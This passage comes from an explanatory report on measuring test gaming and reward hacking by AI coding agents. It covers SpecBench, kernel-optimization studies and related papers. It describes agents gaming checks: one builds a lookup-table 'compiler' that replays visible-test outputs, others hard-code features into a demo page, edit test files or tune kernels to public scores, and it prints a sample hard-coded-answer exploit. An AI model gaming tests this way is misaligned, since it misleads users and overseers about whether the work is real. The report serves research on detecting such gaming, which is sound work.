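The gaming rate is two out of three, or 67%, and programs X and Y count equally in it. X adds little to the average pass-rate gap of 38 points, nearly all of which comes from Y and Z. Neither treatment of X is right in every case, because the one test it failed might concern a trivial rounding difference or a way to log in without a password.

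A less strict threshold changes the gaming rate. If passing 95% of the held-out tests is enough, only Y counts as gaming, and the rate falls to 33%. If 90% is enough for both suites, Z passes the visible suite and fails the held-out one, so the rate is two out of four, or 50%. Researchers who set the threshold after seeing the results can therefore pick the one that gives the rate they prefer.

A pass-rate gap of zero can mean that a program passes every test or that it fails every test. The average gap over many programs also depends on whether each task or each test has equal weight. SpecBench's C compiler task has 299 held-out tests and its SQL database task has 11, so pooling all the tests would give the compiler about 27 times the weight of the database.

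### The effect of suite size

Because a program must pass every test, a larger comprehensive suite gives it more chances to fail. If a program has an independent 0.1% chance of failing each test, its chance of failing at least one of 10 tests is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. With 764 tests, the average in HumanEval+, that chance is 1 − 0.999^764, or about 53%. The expected gap between the two suites in the share of tests passed is zero, since the program passes 99.9% of the tests in each on average.

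Real failures are far from independent. A correct program should pass all the tests, and a wrong one often fails many of them for the same reason, so most extra tests add little. GPT-4's gaming rate with HumanEval+ was 13.8%, far below 53%. The calculation is more realistic for accidental failures, such as a test that occasionally runs out of time or has a wrong expected output.

Even a modest error rate in the tests then has a large effect on an all-or-nothing verdict. In the tests that *X-Coder* (2026) used to train models on competition problems, 5.27% of the labels were wrong. If such errors were independent, a correct program would fail a ten-test suite 42% of the time, but its average share of tests passed would fall by only about five points. *X-Coder* based its training reward on the share of tests passed, which makes the reward less sensitive to a single bad label.

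Suite size also makes gaming rates from different benchmarks hard to compare. A benchmark can have a higher rate because its programs are worse, its comprehensive suite is larger or its shallow suite is smaller.

### Sampling error

If the 200 tasks are a sample of the tasks that a model might face, another sample would give a somewhat different gaming rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a share p observed among m programs, the Wilson interval is

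[p + z²/2m ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 30 failures among 150 passing programs, p is 0.2 and m is 150, and the interval runs from about 14% to 27%. The denominator is 150, not 200, because only the programs that passed S say anything about the gaming rate. With 2 failures among 10 passing programs, the rate would also be 20%, but the interval would run from 6% to 51%.

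The more familiar interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/m), relies on a normal approximation that is poor for small samples. If none of 20 passing programs failed the comprehensive suite, this interval would have zero width, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 16%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with known true scores and found that, with 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

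Both formulas assume one program per task. Suppose the model makes five attempts at each of the 200 tasks, 750 of the 1,000 programs pass S, and 150 of those fail C. Treating the 750 as independent gives an interval from 17% to 23%. But if the model makes the same mistake in all five attempts at a task, the extra attempts add no information, and the interval should still be 14% to 27%. The correct width is usually somewhere between these two.

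Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers in this way. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Miller also shows that more attempts cannot replace more tasks. If the chance of solving each task is spread evenly between 0 and 1, even unlimited attempts at each remove only two-thirds of the variance in the average score, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

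One remedy is to resample by task, a form of the method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats.
2. For each task drawn, include all five attempts.
3. Count the programs that pass S and those that pass S but fail C, and divide to get a gaming rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

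Both the numerator and the denominator vary from one draw to the next, as they would with new tasks. The method does not solve the small-sample problem. If no program in the data failed C after passing S, no draw can contain one, and the interval again runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow when there were few questions.

### Comparing models on shared tasks

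A model that solves harder tasks can have a higher gaming rate simply because the denominator includes those tasks. Suppose model A is the one in the 200-task example, with a gaming rate of 20%. Model B passes S on 90 of the tasks, all of which A also passes, and nine of those 90 programs from B fail C, so B's gaming rate is 10%.

| Tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The 90 tasks on which both pass S | 7 fail C (7.8%) | 9 fail C (10%) |
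| The 60 tasks on which only A passes S | 23 fail C (38.3%) | none pass S |
| All tasks on which the model passes S | 30 of 150 fail C (20%) | 9 of 90 fail C (10%) |

B's overall rate is half of A's, yet A does slightly better on the tasks they share. A has 120 programs that pass both suites, and B has 81. Comparing only shared tasks removes the difference in difficulty, but it leaves out the 60 tasks where the models differ most. A fair comparison therefore also needs the counts for all 200 tasks.

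Testing both models on the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error from those differences. Suppose that, of the 90 shared tasks, both models fail four, only A fails three and only B fails five. The difference is 2.2 points, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Treating the models' results as unrelated would give a standard error of 4.2 points, because that calculation ignores the overlap in the tasks they fail. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends this paired comparison in general, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends it to more than two models.

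A's lead could still easily be due to chance. The models' results differ on only eight tasks, and if each of these were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur 73% of the time.

### Choosing the best of several attempts

Systems often draw several programs for a task and submit one that passes the visible tests. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. On one task, let s be the chance that an attempt passes the visible tests, and let a be the chance that it passes and is also correct. If the attempts are independent and the system picks at random among those that pass, the chance of submitting a correct program after N attempts is

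(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the chance of success levels off at a/s, the share of passing programs that are correct. If at least one attempt passes, the chosen program is wrong with probability 1 − a/s, regardless of the number of attempts.

So extra attempts do not change the gaming rate on a single task. They can still raise it for a whole benchmark, because they bring in tasks that the model rarely solves. Take 100 easy tasks, on each of which an attempt has an 80% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing. On 100 hard tasks, these chances are 1% and 3%. The expected results are:

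| | One attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks with a passing program | 82 | 100 |
| Hard tasks with a passing program | 4 | 87 |
| Correct programs submitted | 81 | 119 |
| Wrong programs submitted | 5 | 68 |
| Gaming rate | 5.8% | 36% |

With 50 attempts, the system solves 38 more tasks but also submits 63 more wrong programs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Stroebl and colleagues found that tasks requiring more attempts were more prone to false accepts. When they assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves.

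Choosing the attempt with the highest visible score also creates a pass-rate gap. Suppose there are ten visible tests, and every attempt has an independent 90% chance of passing each test, visible or held-out. If a model makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes all the visible tests is 98.6%. That attempt will still pass only about 90% of the held-out tests, so selection alone produces a gap of about 10 points.

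The effect can be much larger if some attempts are deliberate exploits. On SpecBench's C compiler task, a search program called AIDE had a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It instead selected the lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. This selection increased the pass-rate gap from 10 points to 97.

### Speed and other continuous scores

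In some tasks, the goal is a program that runs faster or finds a better solution, so no score naturally counts as a pass. A researcher can still compute a gaming rate by setting a threshold t for the visible score u and a threshold r for the held-out score v. The rate is then n(u > t and v ≤ r) / n(u > t).

Zhao and colleagues used such thresholds in an earlier study, included as an appendix to *SpecBench*. In one part, AI agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speedup of the kernel by itself, and the held-out score was the speedup in training a whole AI model that used it. A result counted as reward hacking if the visible speedup was above 1.0 and the held-out speedup was 1.0 or less, or if the held-out run failed. This happened in 73.8% of all results. That is an all-task rate, so the gaming rate must be at least as high.

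The percentage is hard to interpret because the two speedups measure different things. Suppose a kernel takes 2% of the training time and an agent makes it 1.5 times as fast. Overall training speeds up by a factor of only 1.007, and a small timing error could push the measurement below 1.0. A real improvement would then count as reward hacking. Repeated timings and a margin around 1.0 would reduce this problem.

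Zhao and colleagues also measured the gap by subtracting the held-out improvement from the visible one. The honest kernel would have a gap of about 0.49. The other part of the study used ten optimization problems, such as packing and scheduling. Its visible and held-out scores covered different numbers of problem instances but were of the same kind, so they are easier to compare. In 46.8% of the results, only the visible score improved.

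### Published counts

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, calculated a gaming rate, which they called the "test-feedback overfitting rate". They gave language models 31 Python tasks that required a program to work and also resist an attack, such as a file name that points outside the permitted folder. To pass a suite, a program had to pass both its functional and its security tests. The hidden tests covered different behaviors or forms of attack from the visible ones.

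The researchers compared several ways of using the visible tests. In one condition, the model saw only the written requirement. In another, it also saw all the visible tests before writing. In two more, it could revise its program from the first condition up to twice, using raw error logs in one and a structured summary of the failures in the other. Each condition produced 465 programs.

The table applies the same formula to these results and to counts from earlier sections.

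| Study | Programs | Passed shallow suite | Of these, failed comprehensive suite | Gaming rate | Share of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 | 164 | 145 | 20 | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT | 164 | 120 | 16 | 13.3% | 9.8% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet before revision | 449 | 229 | 50 | 21.8% | 11.1% |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | 15,000 | 11,041 | 2,184 | 19.8% | 14.6% |
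| La and colleagues, GameEngineBench | 1,210 | 493 | 209 | 42.4% | 17.3% |
| Liang and colleagues, requirement only | 465 | 213 | 12 | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Liang and colleagues, visible tests shown first | 465 | 389 | 73 | 18.8% | 15.7% |
| Liang and colleagues, revision with raw logs | 465 | 360 | 49 | 13.6% | 10.5% |
| Liang and colleagues, revision with structured summaries | 465 | 360 | 50 | 13.9% | 10.8% |

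GPT-4 and ChatGPT have almost the same gaming rate. GPT-4's score fell by more on HumanEval+ because more of its programs had passed the original tests.

In the security study, showing the tests first more than tripled the gaming rate, but it also raised the number of programs that passed both suites from 201 to 316. A team that judged the methods by gaming rate alone would choose the one that produced the fewest such programs, so Liang and colleagues advise considering the rate alongside overall success.

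The model revised only programs that had failed a visible test, so the 213 that passed at the start stayed the same. Revision with raw logs added 147 programs that passed the visible tests, but 37 of those (25%) failed the hidden tests, compared with 5.6% of the original 213. As in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, the added programs may have been for harder tasks.

The difference in solve rates can be misleading because programs that pass only the hidden tests offset those that pass only the visible ones. On CodeGuard+, one of the three benchmarks in the study, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct wrote 55 programs from the requirement alone. The published percentages imply that 41 passed the visible tests, 42 passed the hidden tests and 37 passed both. Four of the 41 programs that passed the visible tests therefore failed the hidden ones, a gaming rate of 9.8%. But five other programs passed only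 the hidden tests, so the difference in solve rates is −1.8 points.

Liang and colleagues treated the task as the unit of analysis and calculated confidence intervals for success rates from 10,000 resamples by task. With only 31 tasks, none of their comparisons between methods were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pooled gaming rates describe these programs well but are weak evidence about how the methods would rank on new tasks.

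### What a paper must state

A reader can check and reuse a gaming rate if the paper states:

- the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and how the researchers chose which attempts to score
- how many programs passed both suites, only the shallow one, only the comprehensive one and neither
- the denominator of every percentage
- the number of tests in each suite, and whether the comprehensive suite contains the shallow one
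- which tests the program's author could read, run or receive scores from
- the threshold for passing each suite, when the researchers set it, and how they counted crashes and timeouts
- for a pass-rate gap, whether each task or each test has equal weight
- a confidence interval, the method behind it and whether it allows for repeated attempts at the same task
- for a comparison of models, the results on shared tasks as well as on all tasks
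- for speed or another continuous score, what each score measures and how much it varies when the same program runs again

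## How the gap changes with task size, model, search and visible tests

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI released SpecBench to find out what affects the gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests. They compared results across task sizes, models, search methods and sets of visible tests.

### The tasks, the agents and the search methods

SpecBench reports 30 tasks, although its full list has 31 entries. Each task is to build a whole program in C, Python or Go. The reference solutions range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and the visible tests.

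One task is a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard database language. Its 15 visible tests cover features such as `JOIN`, which links two tables, `GROUP BY`, which gathers rows into groups, and `HAVING`, which keeps only groups that meet a condition. Its 11 held-out tests combine these features, as in this query for departments with more than five employees:

```
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
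FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5
```

Agents often wrote separate code for each feature. In one program, the `GROUP BY` code could not find columns that `JOIN` had brought in from the second table, so queries that needed those columns failed. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

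That score is very imprecise because there are only 11 held-out tests. Each test is worth about nine percentage points, and no whole number of passes gives 35%, so the figure may be an average or come from another version of the suite. If the 11 queries are a sample of the combined queries that users might write, 4 passes out of 11 would be consistent with a true rate from 15% to 65%. The scores for the ray tracer (23 held-out tests) and another database task (25) are also imprecise, but less so.

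The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with six models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. In each step of a search, an agent takes an existing version of the program and produces a new one. Zhao and colleagues used three methods to choose which version to work on and which to submit:

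- Linear always continues from the latest version and submits the last one.
- Autoresearch also makes one change after another but keeps the version with the best visible score.
- AIDE builds a tree of versions. It picks the most promising one so far and has the agent draft, debug or improve a program from there.

### Larger programs have larger gaps

The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues fitted a trend to the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds. It rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the paper's abstract gives 28). On that trend, it would rise by about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest.

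The trend has an R-squared of 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues note that some large programs divide into independent parts, while some small ones have features that interact in difficult ways. The trend also describes the worst runs, and a typical run has a smaller gap.

Their explanation is that the connections between a program's parts multiply faster than its visible tests. Ten features form 45 possible pairs, for example, and 40 features form 780. An agent that builds each feature separately therefore has many more ways to fail on a large program. But SpecBench's visible suites hardly grow with the programs at all:

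| Length of reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Average held-out tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 1.2 |

The largest programs have about a ninth as many visible tests per line as the smallest. Their wider gaps could therefore come from their size or from having fewer tests per line, and the experiment can't separate the two. A developer who writes more tests as a project grows might see a much weaker trend.

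Larger tasks also differ from smaller ones in other ways. Seven of the nine smallest tasks are in Python, while all the largest are in C or Go. Agents had ten minutes per step on most tasks and 20 on compiler tasks, so they had less time per line on large programs. The trend is based on many runs, but these cover about 30 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could change the slope considerably.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) offers some independent support for an effect of task difficulty, though not of task size. It ran eight models three times each on 20 tasks and checked the agents' actions for signs of reward hacking. More models tended to attempt reward hacking on tasks with more variable scores, which the study treats as harder. The two tasks with no attempts were among those with the least variable scores.

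### Stronger models have smaller gaps, with exceptions

Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller average gaps on SpecBench, though even the strongest had some gap. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the differences in gap size come almost entirely from the held-out tests.

MMLU is a crude measure of programming ability, and the comparison includes only eight models. Each model also ran in only one agent program (GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and the other six in OpenCode), so some of the apparent effect of the model may come from the agent software.

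Claude Code's results in the same study are hard to reconcile with this trend. Its gap averaged between 43 and 48 points with each of the three search methods, which is large for one of the strongest models. Either the trend has big exceptions or the two comparisons cover different sets of tasks.

A smaller gap also doesn't show that a model is less likely to exploit tests. The held-out tests are harder than the visible ones, so a more capable model would close some of the gap just by building better programs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) instead examined how agents had reached 3,810 passing results and counted the unearned ones, such as those where the agent had found the reference solution. On matched tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the unearned share of passes rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and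 0% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't isolate the effect of the model either, because the agents' software and access differed and the latest models passed fewer of the exploitable tasks. But they do show that a stronger model can use exploits more often than a weaker one.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of problems in evaluating language models, advises against pooling different forms of reward hacking into one rate and draws no general conclusion about model scale. The advice against pooling applies to SpecBench, where a program that mishandles a combined query and one that memorizes the tests both count toward the same average.

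### More search does not reliably close the gap

In SpecBench, the gap did not shrink as the search went on, which suggests that agents were not writing fragile programs first and then repairing them. Zhao and colleagues found that the average gap among the middle half of runs, a measure that reduces the influence of extreme cases, stayed above zero throughout. For Codex and Claude Code, this average started fairly small and increased in later steps. The 90th-percentile gap often grew too.

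No search method was consistently best. With Codex, AIDE produced the highest held-out scores and Autoresearch produced the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE produced the largest gap. The average gap stayed flatter over time with Autoresearch than with the other two methods, but it did not disappear.

Searching longer can fix only the faults that the visible tests reveal. In the security study by Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given the visible tests before it wrote its programs for the CodeGuard+ benchmark, and all 55 programs passed them. Five of the programs failed the hidden tests, but the model had no visible failures to work from and revised nothing, so a larger revision budget would have made no difference.

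A search can also discard a better program for a worse one, as AIDE did on the C compiler task when it chose the lookup table over a real compiler. To build the table, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler already on the machine, and recorded their outputs. The resulting "compiler" works in three steps:

1. It computes a hash of the source code it receives, a short value that identifies the text.
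2. It looks up that value in a table of stored outputs.
3. It produces machine instructions that print the stored output.

AIDE compares programs only by their visible scores. The lookup table scored 97%, so it beat the 7,900-line compiler that Codex had written earlier in the same search, which scored 53%, even though the table passed none of the held-out tests.

Such cases are rare in SpecBench, where Zhao and colleagues found far fewer deliberate exploits than features that did not work together or unhandled edge cases. But other agents have used lookup tables too. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which trained groups of AI agents to work together, lists them among the reward hacks in its training environments.

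### The earlier study of kernels and optimization problems

Zhao and colleagues had already studied longer searches in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each spent 100 steps on every task, with three runs per task. In total, 73.8% of the results on GPU kernels and 46.8% of those on optimization problems from ALE-Bench improved only the public score.

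An agent can make a kernel faster in isolation by tuning it for a few input sizes, lowering its numerical precision or skipping calculations that training requires. The private score, measured by training a whole model with the kernel, can reveal these shortcuts, but it can also miss small, real improvements.

On the kernel tasks, the reward hacking figure rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. In the abstract, this figure is the percentage of reward hacking, but in the body of the paper it is the share of tasks with a public improvement minus the share with a private one. The two measures are equal only if every task that improved privately also improved publicly.

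The rise in the reward hacking rate from 26.4% to 57.8% does not show that later improvements were less genuine. A run can't count as reward hacking until its public score improves, and more runs reach that point with more steps. Even if the share of public improvements that did not carry over to the private score stayed at three quarters, the rate would rise about as much if the share of tasks with a public improvement rose from 35% to 77%. Showing that search itself makes improvements less reliable would require the share of public improvements that failed privately at each step.

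The models' ranking depended on the type of task. In the runs without countermeasures, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on kernels and the highest on ALE-Bench, while the reverse was true of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Kernels | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 43.3% ± 19.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 55.7% ± 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 33.3% ± 13.1 |

The ALE-Bench figures rest on only ten problems, and their margins are wide enough that the order there could be due to chance.

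Zhao and colleagues also had the model review its own search history for signs of reward hacking. On kernels, the reward hacking rate was 78.5% without reviews, 81.6% when each step had a 10% chance of triggering a review, 61.5% with a 15% chance, and 79.9% with a 20% chance. The drop at 15% may well be noise, since there is no obvious reason why 15% would work when 10% and 20% did not. Reviewing after every improvement in the public score lowered the rate to 59.1% on kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, also found that asking agents to reflect on whether their results were valid did not consistently reduce reward hacking, though it had only two runs per condition.

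Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found similar results in an independent study of ALE-Bench, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They recorded searches by four systems that repeatedly alter programs and keep promising versions, and ran the versions with the best public scores on private tests. Of 30 runs, private scores improved in nine, got worse in nine and did not change in 12. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, between nine and 21 of the 30 would count as reward hacking, depending on how many of the 12 had improved publicly.

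Some of the nine declines were small, such as one to three points on the rating scale of AtCoder, the competition site that the problems come from. Others were much larger. On one problem, the search system OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 despite a better public score. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the search system did. This fits SpecBench, where no search method was best with every agent.

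*The Little Scientist* (2026) gives more direct evidence that late search can do harm, because it compares programs from different stages of the same runs. Programs from the final stage, when the search score had reached about 1.0, scored 0.58 to 0.60 on a separate benchmark or found nothing in real data. Programs from the middle of the runs did not show this drop. The comparison covers 36 programs on one scientific task, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

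### Showing the agent more demanding tests

Zhao and colleagues tried adding combined-feature tests to the visible suite, as a developer might after seeing these results. They compared three versions of the visible suite and kept the held-out suite the same. The first version tested features one at a time, the second added tests that combine features, and the third added combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out suite.

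Adding combined tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better tests help when an agent could have built the combinations but had no signal to do so. They argue that on the compiler the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands on closely connected code.

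The SQL improvement is uncertain because it amounts to about three of the 11 held-out tests. The compiler result is also uncertain, because gaps ranged from 0 to 99 points across AIDE runs. With only a handful of runs, one more that produced a lookup table could raise the average gap by 25 points, even without any conflicting demands.

The gap is also a poor measure of whether changing the visible tests improves programs, because the change affects the visible score directly. Suppose a program passes 100% of a simple visible suite and 65% of the held-out tests. If harder visible tests lower its visible score to 74%, the gap falls from 35 points to 9 even though the program is the same. The held-out score alone would show whether the programs improved.

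In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) avoided this problem by using one suite throughout and varying only whether the agent could run it. At Microsoft, they had GitHub Copilot's coding agent rebuild an interactive React data table in Angular, another web framework, using the working React version as the specification. The agent had to deliver a library of components that other developers could reuse. The researchers ran the task 18 times, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5.

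In six runs, the agent could not use the 222 tests, and its libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12, it could run the tests and see each test's name and result but not its code. In eleven of those runs, the library passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

Access to the full suite nearly solved the problem by score, but in 7 of the 12 runs the agent wrote at least one major feature, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into a demonstration page. It had built this page because the tests had to operate the table on a web page. The library's own version of the feature was either missing or unused, which Ma and colleagues confirmed by disabling library code. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. The same change made 12 of the 29 fail in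 a Claude run where the page used the library properly. In another GPT-5.5 run, the agent put everything in one 1,758-line file and delivered no library.

The agents did this even though the task statement asked for reusable parts and, in half of the 12 runs, the instructions described the tests as an aid rather than the goal. GPT-5.5 left library features missing or unused in five of its six runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in two. These results come from one task with a few runs per condition, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But they show that visible tests can improve the behavior they check while the agent neglects a requirement the tests cannot check. Held-out tests of the table's behavior would not have exposed the missing library either, because the page behaved correctly.

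### Claude's C Compiler

Zhao and colleagues also scored a C compiler that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written outside SpecBench. The compiler was built at Anthropic for just under $20,000, according to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, and can compile the Linux kernel and many other real programs. On SpecBench's C compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median gap of 55 points for AIDE's programs.

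The percentages correspond to 45 of 46 visible tests and 249 of 299 held-out tests. Of the held-out tests, 88 combine features in valid programs and 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid ones. The other 150 come from the GCC torture suite, a large collection of C programs for testing compilers. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that the compiler accepted. For example, it compiled a program that passes three values to a function that takes two, and another that declares the same variable twice.

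The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which tests the held-out suite includes. The torture tests were not held out from this compiler, since the agents had used that suite during development. Zhao and colleagues say that the compiler passes the full torture suite and over 97% of the valid combined tests. If it passed all 150 torture tests and 86 of the 88 combined ones, removing each of the other groups would have this effect:

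| Held-out tests counted | Passed | Share passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 249 of 299 | 83% | 14.5 points |
| Without tests of invalid programs | 236 of 238 | 99% | −1 point |
| Without torture tests | 99 of 149 | 66% | 31 points |

This result does not fit Zhao and colleagues' main account of the gap. They describe a positive gap as a sign that a program passes tests of single features but fails when the features must work together. Claude's C Compiler combines features very well, and they attribute its failures instead to a type of requirement that the torture suite never tests. The agents also had not worked against SpecBench's visible tests, so the gap can't measure how far they tailored the compiler to those tests.

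The same 61 tests affect every agent on the compiler task. A compiler that handles every valid program but never rejects an invalid one would lose 20 points on the held-out suite. The visible tests that Zhao and colleagues describe cover only features of valid programs, such as arithmetic and pointers, so whether that loss is fair depends on whether the specification requires error messages. Someone who asks for a C compiler would presumably want it to report errors in invalid programs, but that is separate from whether its features work together.

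Zhao and colleagues also cite the compiler as evidence that a gap can remain under careful human guidance. They describe it as 186,000 lines of code, written under continuous human supervision and tested entirely against the torture suite. Carlini reports about 100,000 lines, a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites, including the torture suite, and agents that worked without active human intervention. Carlini did design the testing system and add tests when the agents kept making the same mistakes. The agents kept developing the compiler after Carlini's account appeared, which may explain the differences in length and pass rate, but not the disagreement about supervision. The case is therefore weak evidence about human guidance.

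The agents also tested the compiler on real projects such as SQLite, Redis and the Linux kernel, and compared its results on the kernel with GCC's. These demanding tests would not reveal whether the compiler accepts invalid programs, because the projects consist of code meant to compile.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and the Swift language, reached a related conclusion by reading the code. In a review quoted in *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), he compares the compiler to a competent textbook implementation but says several design choices suggest "optimization toward passing tests rather than building general abstractions."

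## Telling gaming apart from honest failure

A held-out test can show that a program is wrong, but not how it came to be wrong. Both of these programs pass the three simple visible tests from the theater example, which check each pricing rule on its own:

```
# Program 1
def price(tickets, member):
    answers = {(1, False): 10, (6, False): 48, (1, True): 5}
    return answers.get((tickets, member), 0)

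# Program 2
def price(tickets, member):
    if member:
        return 5
    return 8 * tickets if tickets >= 5 else 10 * tickets
```

Program 1 is a deliberate exploit. Program 2 is a shortcut that follows the rules for non-members but charges every member $5, which fits the only visible test with a member. The faulty program from earlier sections, which subtracts the $5 before taking 20% off, also passes the three tests, but its author probably just misread the specification. For a member buying six tickets, the three programs return 0, 5 and 44 instead of 43, and all three count equally toward the gaming rate.

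### What counts as gaming

Researchers disagree about which of these programs game the tests. Under a broad definition, all three do, because each scores better than it deserves. Under a narrow definition, only programs that avoid the task do, which covers the table of answers and perhaps the shortcut.

*How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case for the broad definition of gaming. The BLAS are standard routines for matrix arithmetic, and chip makers supply their own fast versions. The paper's tests grade a version A, B or C by how well it limits rounding errors. The paper defines gaming as getting a higher grade than deserved, "intentionally or unintentionally", by doing well on the hard cases in the tests but not on all hard cases.

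A developer could do this by accident with one of their tests. It multiplies two random matrices after setting some rows of the first and some columns of the second to zero. The ordinary method returns exact zeros in the corresponding places. Faster methods based on Strassen's algorithm, which cannot earn an A, usually leave small errors there. But a developer might make a Strassen-like routine more accurate by rescaling each row and column first. Rows of zeros can't be rescaled, so the code handles them separately and fills in exact zeros. The routine then passes a test meant to rule it out, although its developer was only trying to improve it.

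Vendors usually keep their code secret, so a grader cannot read it or judge anyone's motives, and customers get inaccurate results whatever the motive. Demmel and colleagues also describe a competition for fast matrix routines that drew about 15,000 submissions. Others found that some leading entries crashed on matrix sizes that the tests did not include. One leading entrant had read neither the problem specification nor the code that a language model wrote for the entry, so it is hard to say whose motive would matter in such a case.

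SpecBench (Zhao et al.) also defines reward hacking broadly. It treats the gap between visible and held-out test scores as a measure of reward hacking, even though few of the failures it found were deliberate exploits.

The main objection to a broad definition of gaming is that it can make a weak programmer look like a cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* collected about 750 coding problems, planted 26 kinds of weakness in the graders, and compared each program's reward from a weak grader with its reward from a secure one. Many of the apparent hacks were honest programs with bugs that the weak grader had too few tests to catch. The smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, did well at "exploiting" poor test coverage because it often missed edge cases when it tried to solve the problem properly.

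Gaming and honest failure also need different remedies. More visible tests help an agent find an honest bug, but they may only give an exploiting agent more answers to copy. An exploit, unlike a bug, also gives reason to doubt the agent's other work. *Countdown-Code* therefore counts a program as reward hacking only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns hard-coded answers that would not work on other inputs.

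Narrow definitions can also include programs that the broad one leaves out. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) counts a run as reward hacking if the agent hard-codes an answer or edits the test files, even if it submits a correct program. In the main experiment, 193 runs met this definition. In 70 of them, the agent had edited a test file but submitted a correct program, so a definition based on outcomes would exclude them.

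The broad definition is useful for deciding whether to use a program, and the narrow one for deciding whether to trust the agent that wrote it. Measurements based on the broad definition don't justify conclusions about gaming in the narrow sense.

### Checking held-out failures by hand

EvilGenie, the benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, allows a direct comparison of the two definitions because people reviewed the suspicious programs. It first appeared in November 2025 and was revised in May 2026. It has 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming competition problems. An agent has ten minutes per problem to work in a folder that contains the problem statement, a template, the visible tests and a script that runs them. The agent can edit every file, so it could easily change the tests or copy their answers. The researchers don't tell the agent about the held-out tests,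 a random 30% of the total (up to ten per problem).

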